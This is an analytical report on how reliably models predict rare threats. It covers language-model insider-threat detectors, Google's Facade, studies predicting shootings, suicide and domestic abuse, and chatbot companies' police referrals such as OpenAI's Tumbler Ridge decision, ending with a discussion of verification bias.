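An analyst who receives an alarm will want to know what caused it. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* tested explanations of alarms from detectors trained on CERT. Each detector read a text describing what one employee did on one day, along with profile information such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. The detector's score reflects how hard all of this text was to predict.

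On release 4.2, the study compared each insider's incident days with the same person's normal days. The full score had an AUC of 0.68, while a score based only on how hard the behaviour was to predict had an AUC of 0.85. The profile text had therefore been adding noise. An employee with an unusual profile could score high on many ordinary days, so the same people would keep getting false alarms.

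The usual way of calculating the AUC can hide this problem because it compares incident days with everyone's normal days. In these data, more than 99% of these comparisons involved two different people. A detector could do well on them by identifying unusual employees, without identifying which of their days involved misconduct.

One way to explain an alarm is to look inside the model for *features*, patterns of neuron activity that are stronger on incident days. The features the study selected depended heavily on which employees it used for comparison. On release 6.2, which has five insiders, the five features it first selected were active on only 14 of 73 incident days held back for testing, and those 14 days came from two people.

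The study also removed selected features from a detector trained on release 4.2. Its predictions got worse, so the detector was using the features. If the features represented misconduct, removing them should have worsened predictions more on incident days than on normal days. But compared with removing a control set of other features, the effect was no greater on incident days.

Even the evidence that a model relies on certain features can be fragile. Researchers usually compare the effect of removing the features with that of a similar change that leaves them in place, and there are several reasonable ways to define "similar". In 33 of 34 runs, a small shift in that definition, chosen to weaken the measured effect as much as possible, removed at least 58% of it or reversed it. Random shifts of the same size usually made little difference. Someone who picks the definition after seeing the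 results could therefore make the effect disappear, though this doesn't mean that most explanations are wrong.

An explanation comes from the same model and logs as the score, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. It is useful if it leads the analyst to something they can check, such as a transfer of files to a private account.

### Facade and real corporate logs

Google has used Facade since 2018. It learns which employees normally use which documents, databases and internal websites, but it isn't a language model and doesn't read the contents of documents. It compares a person's job and close colleagues with the people who have previously opened the same item, and gives a high score when they don't match. Its developers train it on ordinary activity, using random mismatches between people and items as artificial examples of suspicious access.

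Kantchelian and colleagues tested it on the real activity of a company with more than 100,000 full-time employees. Fifteen volunteers spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal area of work, such as plans for the next hardware product, and left 980 attack-related events in the logs. The harmless activity is therefore far more realistic than in any of the simulations, but the attacks were still staged.

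The paper reports a false alarm rate of 0.0003% for single events. If analysts checked events from most to least suspicious, they would reach the first attack event within the top 3 in a million. Google has about 10 billion events a year once repeated events are removed, so this would take about 80 checks a day. That threshold would catch only the highest-ranked of the 980 attack events. To find events from three of the four types of target, analysts would have to check 1 event in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day.

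Kantchelian and colleagues point out that finding one event can be enough, because the investigation that follows may uncover the rest. But they consider checking single events too expensive, so they also tested a system that ranks people by their combined events over a week. With ten people audited a day, the system found 3 or 4 of the 15 volunteers.

The paper calls this a false alarm rate below 0.01%, because ten people are less than 0.01% of the workforce, but that is a daily rate. Ten audits every working day come to about 2,500 a year, or 2.5% of a workforce of 100,000 if no one is audited twice. This is close to the 2% of harmless employees that most models flagged in *OrgForge-IT*.

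If 10 of 100,000 employees attacked in a year and behaved like the volunteers, Facade would catch 2 or 3 of them, so about 1 audit in 1,000 would find an insider. With 100 such insiders, about 1 in 100 would. Both figures rest on much stronger evidence than those in the top row of the earlier table. They are lower mostly because Facade missed about three quarters of the volunteers.

The calculation assumes, as the test did, that analysts recognise every attacker they audit, but analysts tired of false alarms may miss some. The paper says that Facade found several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use. It doesn't say how many audits that took, so we can't calculate Facade's precision in practice.

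The volunteers were also well suited to Facade, because it looks for people who open things outside their normal work. An engineer who copies their own project's designs before joining a competitor may never do that. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for such cases, and Google relies on other defences for them.

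## Evidence from violence and suicide prediction with follow-up

Researchers can rarely check terrorism and insider-threat tools against what people went on to do. They can do this more easily for shootings, suicide and domestic abuse, because police and health services keep records on many thousands of people and the outcomes are common enough to count. In several studies, researchers scored a large group, looked up what happened over the following months, and compared the predicted risks with the actual rates.

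### Shooting victims in Chicago

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski et al., 2022) used 20 years of Chicago police records to predict who would be shot within 18 months. The model estimated this risk for people with at least one arrest, or at least two reports as a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. It combined many decision trees and used 1,411 facts about each person, including the recent arrests of people arrested with them. The researchers trained it on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018.

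Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) became shooting victims, compared with 0.9% of everyone scored and 0.16% of the city's population. To check calibration, Heller and colleagues divided everyone into 100 equal groups by score. In most groups, the average predicted risk was close to the share who became victims. The risk was about 12% in the top group and 8% in the next.

The high precision depends heavily on the base rate. Future victims were about 23 times as likely as the others scored to be in the top 500. At the imagined city's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same likelihood ratio would give a precision of about 0.02%.

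The model also missed most victims. The 500 people with the highest scores included 2% of Chicago's 4,244 victims in the period, and the top 4,244 included 11.5%. A third of the victims had too little recent police contact to receive a score.

Heller and colleagues chose to predict shooting victims rather than shooters because records of shooters are poor. In the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings and fewer than half of homicides. A model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to arrest, and nobody could check its scores against a complete list of shooters. Records of victims are nearly complete, because most people with gunshot wounds seek treatment and Illinois hospitals must report them.

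The predictions for Black people, who are over-represented in police data, were right on average. Those for Hispanic people were slightly too high near the top of the scale. But 78% of Black male victims had a score, compared with half or fewer of the victims in other groups. A score can therefore be calibrated within each group and still miss far more people in some groups than in others.

The study doesn't show that anyone can predict who will shoot. Heller and colleagues argue against using the scores to direct police, and suggest offering social services instead. They estimate that a programme that halved the risk of the top 500 would be worth up to $190,900 per person. READI Chicago, a programme of this kind, took some referrals from a closely related model and others from outreach workers. Among the men the outreach workers referred, serious violence fell only for those the model also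 rated as high-risk. The workers knew things that weren't in the police files, which may be why the two sources worked better together.

### Suicide attempts and deaths

Belsher and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed models that use health records and similar data to identify patients at risk. The review covered 64 models and more than 14 million people in five countries, according to HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant inaccuracy*. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* reports that most of these models had an overall accuracy of at least 80% but a precision of 1% or less.

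The low precision comes mainly from the base rate, as a comparison of two outcomes shows. Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, built separate models for attempts and deaths within 90 days. These are their results for the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores:

| Outcome | AUC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
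| Suicide attempt | 0.85 | 43% | 5.4% |
| Suicide death | 0.86 | 48% | 0.26% |

The model for deaths ranked patients slightly better, but its precision was about 20 times lower because deaths were much rarer than attempts.

A longer prediction period raises precision in the same way. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, precision was 0.19% for deaths within a week of discharge and 1.6% for deaths within 180 days. The detection rate barely changed, from 41% to 45%.

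More complicated models have added little. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, an ensemble had a precision of 11.1% for suicide attempts in the top 1% of mental health visits by predicted risk, compared with 10.4% for a simpler model. In Chicago, a linear model using ten facts per person found 419 victims among its 4,244 highest-scored people, while the full model found 486. Better use of the same records may therefore bring only modest gains, though a language model can also read text that these models ignored.

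Clinicians disagree about whether such low precision makes the models useless. NICE, England's health guidance body, advises against using them to predict repeat self-harm. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues that low precision is inevitable for rare outcomes and can still justify inexpensive help. It cites an analysis of US primary care that calculated how precise a model must be at predicting suicide deaths to be cost-effective, assuming it wrongly flags 5% of patients who would not die by suicide. The required precision was 0.07% if flagged patients received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and 0.2% if they received a course of therapy.

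The 0.26% in the table is above both thresholds, although it comes from mental health clinics, where the costs and benefits may differ. That figure would be far too low to justify detaining anyone.

### Domestic abuse in Greater Manchester

Police in England and Wales usually assess domestic abuse with a questionnaire called DASH. An officer asks the victim 27 questions and then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared these grades with what happened over the next year in Greater Manchester. Another report involving the same couple, with either an injury or a sexual offence, followed 11.8% of calls.

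The "high risk" grade had a detection rate of 11.2% and a false alarm rate of 8.2%, so its likelihood ratio was only about 1.4. Its AUC was 0.515, barely better than chance. The grades were right 82.3% of the time, while predicting "no further violence" for everyone would have been right 88.2% of the time.

The AUC is more worrying than the lower accuracy, because it means the grades hardly separated the more dangerous cases from the rest. The AUC may understate how good the grades were, since a high grade brings protection, which may prevent the violence it predicts. Removing the high-risk cases made little difference to Grogger and colleagues' own models, but this doesn't show how well the officers' grades would have predicted violence if nobody had acted on them.

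Machine learning predicted violence better from two years of criminal records than from the DASH answers. Grogger and colleagues trained a model on the records to treat a missed case as about ten times as bad as a false alarm. It missed 587 violent cases in the test data, while the officers' grades missed 1,702. Much of this improvement came from flagging more calls, roughly 45% compared with the officers' 8.5%. When limited to flagging about as many calls as the officers, the model still missed fewer violent cases. Adding the DASH answers to the criminal records reduced the misses only from 587 to 561.

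The results concern ranking and yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show whether a stated risk of 20% would have been right. Grogger and colleagues also decided not to predict grievous bodily harm, the most serious category of injury, because it occurred in only about 1% of cases and they considered it "essentially unforecastable". The Chicago model succeeded with an outcome about as rare, so rarity alone doesn't rule out prediction, but the Chicago researchers had about twice as many people in their test period alone, and much longer histories.

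Human assessors can also greatly overestimate risk without anyone noticing. Hogan, Davidge and Corabian (2021), in *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race*, describe the Baxstrom patients, whom US authorities held in secure facilities because professionals considered them dangerous. Few of them committed further violence after a Supreme Court decision led to their transfer out of those facilities.

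### Calibration in new places

A model calibrated in one hospital system may give the wrong percentages in another if the base rate, the patients or the way staff record events differs. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found that researchers had tested only 14 on data from outside the original study. The original studies had checked calibration for only 15.

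The few external checks had mixed results. Simon and colleagues' models for suicide deaths overestimated risk two- to fourfold for patients in the top 0.5% of scores. One of their models for suicide attempts underestimated risk at a new centre until researchers recalibrated it. Another team's model for suicide attempts within 30 days was extremely badly calibrated in both external tests, though recalibration helped in the second.

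OxMIS, a tool from the University of Oxford that estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness, did much better. Its predictions matched the observed rates well in two external tests, except that it overestimated some risks above 5%. In one of the tests, only 1.3% of patients had a predicted risk that high.

Some of the poor calibration was avoidable. Developers had made the outcome artificially common in the training data for 41 models, but corrected only one of these models to the true base rate.

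A related Oxford tool, OxMIV, estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will be violent within a year. Fazel and Scola explain in *Violence Risk Assessment* that its developers used data on more than 75,000 patients in Sweden, and that researchers have since tested and updated it for patients in England, Germany and the Netherlands. It uses 16 facts about the patient and gives a range if some are unknown. It never displays a risk above 20%, because its estimates become less accurate at very high levels. A chatbot asked for a percentage can give a higher figure unless someone adds a similar limit.

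Most violence models have had much less scrutiny. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of "black box" models, whose workings are hard to interpret. Most studies reported an AUC, and these ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only eight reported calibration and only three tested a model on outside data. (Fazel, who helped develop the Oxford tools, is an author of both reviews.)

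Two of the 38 studies concerned extremism, and 61% of the people in them (1,420 of 2,328) had the outcome. Without the odds correction, a model calibrated to such a sample would greatly overstate the risk in any ordinary population.

### Language models and clinical notes

McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, gave language models the discharge notes of 11,954 patients from two hospitals, 1,995 of whom later died by suicide or accident. McCoy and Perlis included accidents because death certificates may record some suicides as accidents. The other patients were similar in age, sex, general health and several other respects. The researchers listed known risk factors in the prompt and asked the models for the risk of suicide within 12 months, as a number from 0 to 1.

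GPT-4o ranked the patients with a c-statistic of 0.67. The c-statistic is much like the AUC but accounts for when people died. A small reasoning model scored 0.64, the same as its base model, so reasoning training hadn't improved its ranking. The matching also made the task harder, because a patient's age and sex could add little to the accuracy of the ranking. McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither GPT-4o nor the reasoning model is good enough for clinical use, though they expect models to improve.

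McCoy and Perlis describe GPT-4o's scores in their earlier work as well calibrated, but calibration in this sample wouldn't carry over to an ordinary hospital. One in six patients in the sample had died by suicide or accident, compared with about 1 in 230 of the 458,053 adults the researchers sampled from. The prompt may also have raised the scores by giving 0.4 as an example score, which would be an extraordinarily high risk of suicide for a typical hospital patient.

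In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) studied the notes of 27,241 US veterans, 4,584 of whom died by suicide. They used fairly small language models to turn the notes into numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers. They left out notes from the six days before a death, which might have described the crisis itself.

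The best AUC from the text of the notes alone was 0.644. Levy and colleagues had matched each veteran who died with living veterans who had a similar score from the health service's existing suicide model, so this figure mostly reflects what the notes add to that score. The notes therefore contained a little new information. Adding facts such as diagnoses and prescriptions raised the best AUC to 0.748. The notes helped less for veterans already rated highest-risk, for whom the language models' AUC was at most 0.611.

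There is less evidence on violence. Kozhevnikova and colleagues found five studies that used software to analyse the text of police reports or medical records, and one study built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Current frontier models would probably extract more from a file than the tools in these studies, but how much more is unknown.

### What made calibration possible

The successful models started with groups in which the risk was already concentrated. In Chicago, people who met the police-contact rule became shooting victims at 70 times the rate of those who didn't, so that simple rule had already selected a high-risk group before the model scored anyone. No routine record is known to identify a group in which 1% will carry out a mass attack. Tip-offs might, but researchers would have to follow up the people reported to find out.

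These studies also recorded many events. A common rule is to test a model on new data that includes at least 100 people who had the outcome, and the Chicago test had 2,827. In the imagined city, collecting 100 attackers would take ten years, during which both the attackers and the model would probably change. Checking whether a score corresponds to a 1% risk would take about 10,000 people with that score, of whom about 100 would attack if the estimate were right. Pooling data from many countries would help, but it could hide differences between them.

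Outcomes are easier to record for mass attacks than for most threats, because a mass shooting is much harder to overlook than domestic abuse or the theft of files. Matching the attacker to an earlier score is harder, since the company that scored a user may not know the person's real name. An attack that the police prevent also leaves no outcome to record.

Recalibration is the hardest condition to meet. Hospitals can compare a year of predictions with a year of suicide attempts and adjust the model. A police force whose area has had no attack in a decade can't do the same. If it borrows another country's figures, it has to assume that the other country's base rate and warning signs also apply locally.

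Developers could predict an outcome more common than mass murder, such as any serious assault, and check those probabilities properly. This might produce a useful tool for offering help or deciding which files to read first. But a 10% risk of assault can't be converted into a risk of mass murder without knowing how many people with that score later commit mass murder, and there are too few cases to estimate that.

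## Chatbot companies that refer users to the police

OpenAI alone has hundreds of millions of users. US law generally allows chatbot companies to alert the police in an emergency but doesn't require them to. Every referral for possible violence involves a prediction about one person. Unlike the researchers who studied shootings and suicide, the companies have published no follow-up showing how often these predictions are right.

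### OpenAI's process

OpenAI's statement of April 2026 describes four stages:

1. Automated systems search what users write and do for signs of harm. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it.
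3. In the few cases with signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk using "structured criteria".
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

All the stages seem to rely mainly on what the user did on OpenAI's own service, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The police can find out whether a user owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour, which OpenAI can't easily do, so a referral may be the first step that brings in new evidence.

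OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard doesn't specify a probability, so two reviewers could agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about whether a 1% risk is credible. A probability threshold based on the harms of false alarms and missed threats would settle the disagreement, but only if OpenAI had calibrated probabilities to compare with it.

OpenAI also has milder options than calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026 the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone fixates on seriously harming another person.

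### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't report it. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded several others (date and age from Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Five of the dead were students at the town's secondary school, as The Canadian Press reported in *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

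Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain why the company had not referred the account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. Several months before the letter, OpenAI had started working with outside experts to refine its criteria. Under the revised criteria, it can refer a user who poses an imminent risk even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

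O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria were in force before February, as the letter suggests, such a review might have led the company to report this user in time.

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, point out that the account had already been through detection and human review. OpenAI's threshold for a referral therefore determined the outcome, and better detection would not have changed it.

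Whether the threshold was too high depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying. The police could have looked into all of them if there were 10, but if there were 10,000, a rule that referred this attacker would also have referred thousands of people who never attacked anyone. OpenAI presumably knows roughly how many such accounts it banned, but it hasn't published a figure.

Nobody can say whether a report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. Officers might have found weapons, a reason to keep watching, or nothing that justified further action.

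### What the published numbers leave out

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which countries received them, how many led to arrests or charges, how many users it screened, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to news reports of two cases. Even if both were real plots, we could infer almost nothing from them about the other 200 or so.

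OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't said whether this will include the outcomes of referrals. The totals on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 include 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports about child safety, but not the number of referrals for violence.

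Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company doesn't say how many bans concerned violence.

Dividing 42,000 by 398,000 gives about 11%, and dividing it by 11.4 million gives 0.4%, but neither figure is the false alarm rate for bans. The first covers only people who appealed, and someone with a good case is probably more likely to appeal. The second would be right only if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and some of them may simply have opened an account with a competitor.

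An appeal also determines whether a user broke Anthropic's rules, rather than whether the user is dangerous. Anthropic could correctly uphold a ban on a harmless user who wrote a violent threat as a joke. To calculate a false alarm rate for violence, Anthropic would have to know how many harmless people its systems screened and how many of them it flagged as dangerous. OpenAI's referral total doesn't provide this information either, because some of the people it referred may have been real attackers and others harmless.

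### How low the false alarm rate must be

The referral total sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate of OpenAI's whole process. Cheon and colleagues cite an estimate that around 10% of the world's adults, or roughly 600 million people, had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. If OpenAI referred 200 different users in a quarter, the false alarm rate for that quarter would be about 1 in 3 million, or 0.00003%, even if all 200 were harmless. The limit is probably lower now because ChatGPT has more users.

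That is far below the error rate of any detector in the earlier sections. The NSA's better courier classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.008%, which would produce 48,000 needless referrals among 600 million people. But a company can easily achieve a very low false alarm rate by referring hardly anyone to the police.

Precision depends on how many of the 200 would have attacked someone, which nobody knows. Suppose that between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 users would carry out a serious attack in a year if nobody stopped them. Among 600 million users, that is between 15 and 1,500 attackers a quarter. All of these invented outcomes are compatible with 200 referrals:

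| Attackers among users | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Precision | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 197 | 1.5% | 20% | 1 in 3.0 million |
| 15 | 15 | 185 | 7.5% | 100% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 1,500 | 20 | 180 | 10% | 1.3% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1,500 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 10% | 1 in 12 million |

In the first three rows, the false alarm rate hardly changes while precision rises almost sevenfold. If there are only 15 attackers, precision can't exceed 7.5%, however good the reviewers are. If there are 1,500, OpenAI can't have referred more than 13% of them. Precision and the detection rate can both be high only if there are close to 200 attackers.

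Precision would be much higher if stalking, assault and threats against a former partner counted along with mass shootings, but OpenAI's total doesn't separate them.

The calculation also shows how much the automated first stage has to filter out. If it flagged 1% of users, as the model in the imagined city did, staff would have to read 6 million accounts each quarter, which would take 7,500 full-time reviewers at half an hour per account. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content.

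If OpenAI had 100 reviewers for this work, they could read 80,000 accounts a quarter, or 1 user in 7,500, and would refer about 1 in 400 of those users. Automated systems would have excluded the other users without anyone reading their conversations. If one of them was a real attacker, OpenAI would probably find out only from the news.

### Arrests that followed a referral

In September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The following night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company told the police, who arrested her at home. Wilkins reports that prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida.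 The sheriff said she had described using Claude like a "diary".

The charge concerns what she wrote, so a conviction would not show that she was going to attack the sheriff's office. It would make the referral a success only if the aim was to detect threatening words. The charge itself may be open to dispute. Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats apply only if the writer sent the threat to another person or another person could have seen it. Courts may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot meets that condition.

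In another Florida case, the police had much more evidence. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT over about two months that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed his ChatGPT messages to the local sheriff. When officers checked on the woman, she told them he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media, and she had screenshots of many of the messages he had sent her.

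He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea deal, he got eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction on his record. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

This referral was clearly useful because it led officers to a woman who was being harassed. The screenshots are also independent evidence, which rereading the chat can't provide. But the guilty plea establishes only that he stalked and threatened her, not that he would have killed her. If he never kills her, that may be because the police stopped him or because he was never going to.

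The outcome of a case in Brazil is even less certain. Rijo describes a farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the plan was real, but if the lawyer is right, it was a false alarm that did far more harm than a needless visit.

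The lawyer also objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The records in the stalking case also lacked the replies. Replies can change the meaning of a message, for instance by showing that the user and ChatGPT were writing a story, so leaving them out could lead police to overestimate the risk. Police could also underestimate it if the missing replies show that the user kept asking for help with a plan after ChatGPT refused.

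Not every referral leads to an arrest. Brinsa describes a Claude user in San Francisco who, on a Friday in August 2026, said he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police more than three days later, on Tuesday morning, which would have been too late to prevent an attack that weekend. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

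These cases became public because of an arrest or a journalist's enquiries, so they can't show what usually happens after a referral. Referrals that end with an officer talking to the user and closing the file rarely make the news.

### The case for earlier warnings

British Columbia complains that OpenAI failed to notify the police (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). The province sued the company in September 2026 (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting have also filed lawsuits. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*).

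ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. They want humans to review high-risk conversations about guns, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

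The case for a lower threshold is stronger than the likely low precision suggests. A chatbot company may be the only one to see a warning, since people tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else. Referrals are also still so rare that if OpenAI doubled its rate, police worldwide would receive only about 800 more reports a year. If 1,000 needless visits do as much harm as one death, as assumed earlier, saving one life would justify those extra reports even if nearly all of them were wrong.

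But the arrests show that a false alarm can do much more harm than a police visit does. If each needless referral led to weeks in custody, the same 800 reports would have to save many more lives to be justified. The right threshold for referral therefore depends as much on how the police respond as on how well the company predicts.

Legislation so far focuses on how chatbots behave. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) describes Canada's proposed Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would establish crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She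 has since also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Law professor Robert Diab thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough. The bill had not become law by late September 2026.

Some scholars would go further and create a duty to warn. Cheon and colleagues describe Lior's proposal for a narrow duty that courts would apply case by case. The duty would be modeled on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that required therapists to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

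A therapist is much better placed than a chatbot company to judge whether someone is dangerous. The therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and has perhaps a few dozen patients, some of whom came because they were already in trouble. A company screening 600 million people faces a far lower base rate and usually can't ask. If courts held companies liable for every attacker they missed but not for needless referrals, companies would have a strong incentive to report anyone who might conceivably be dangerous.

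### The case for protecting confidences

Christakis, whom Cheon and colleagues also discuss, objects that companies decide privately and at scale whether to refer users to the police, under emergency disclosure rules written for email. Their criteria, referral totals and error rates are mostly secret. Marks warned in 2019 that automated searches for suicidal posts on social media could lead to confrontations with the police or unnecessary stays in psychiatric hospitals. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring cases of self-harm to the police, which avoids some of this harm.

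People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Cheon and colleagues cite research that found views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. They acknowledge that this is evidence by analogy, and nobody has shown that police referrals have the same effect on chatbot users. But if 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT users stopped asking for help with violent or frightening thoughts, that would be 60,000 people, compared with 200 referrals a quarter.

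Police referrals could also make detection worse if attackers learn to hide their plans from chatbots while people who use Claude as a diary never think about the police.

### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues examined how clearly companies explain when they will refer users to the police. In October 2026 they collected public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They compared 27 of them with eight criteria, drawn mostly from US rules on when doctors, therapists and communications providers may break confidentiality. For example, the harm should be serious and normally imminent, the target should normally be identifiable, and a human should review the case before any referral.

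OpenAI did best of the six companies. It was the only one to limit referrals to imminent risks of physical harm, to say that humans assess cases before a referral, and to describe the process from detection to referral. But its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments for broader reasons, such as protecting property, and OpenAI doesn't say which document takes precedence. If the privacy policy does, none of the six limits referrals to threats to life or physical safety.

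Anthropic's terms allow it to report, at its "sole discretion", serious harm to people or property. Google and xAI say they may disclose information to protect safety, but don't name the police as a recipient. None of the six companies requires an identifiable target, states which facts lead to a referral, or promises to tell users that it has reported them.

Three of the study's authors made the ratings. All three agreed on 41 of 48, but they had worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were right. The study also covers only public documents, so it doesn't show whether a company with vague terms has careful internal rules, or whether a company with a clear policy follows it.

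Cheon and colleagues propose that companies normally refer only imminent threats to an identifiable target. Companies could also refer a user whose conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, if a human reviewer confirms that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. Prosecutors would need a judge's approval to use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Under this proposal, the police could investigate the woman in Bonita Springs immediately, but charging her over the messages alone would require a judge's approval.

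Their rule might not have led to a referral before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If OpenAI was right that the conversations showed no credible and imminent planning, the account would probably have met neither the normal test nor the exception. Under its looser criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account, but it would also have reported an unknown number of other people.

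## How to evaluate a rare-threat model honestly

Arrest counts alone can't give OpenAI the precision of its referrals, because it would also need to know what the people it referred would have done if nobody had called the police. To calculate its detection rate, it would need to know what happened to the users it never flagged. Anyone who tests a threat model has the same problem with labels, and no choice of metric can make up for bad labels.

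### Threats that nobody finds

Suppose an employer has 10,000 staff, 10 of whom steal files in a year. A model flags 5 of the thieves and 100 harmless employees. Investigators check all 105 and correctly identify the 5 thieves. The employer finds one of the other 5 thieves by accident. It then knows of 6 thieves, 5 of whom the model flagged, so the detection rate appears to be 83% when it is actually 50%.

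Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to Begg and Greenes (1983). Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the machine-learning version, *selective labels*, in 2017. The employer's records would also make bad training data, because they list the four undiscovered thieves as honest.

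Auditing a random sample of unflagged people gives an unbiased estimate of how many threats a model missed, but when threats are rare, the estimate from a single small audit can be far off. Suppose investigators audit 500 of 9,895 unflagged employees, and the model missed 5 thieves. Each person in the sample represents about 20 unflagged employees. There is a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the thieves, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains one, the estimate is about 20, so no single audit of this size can give an answer close to 5.

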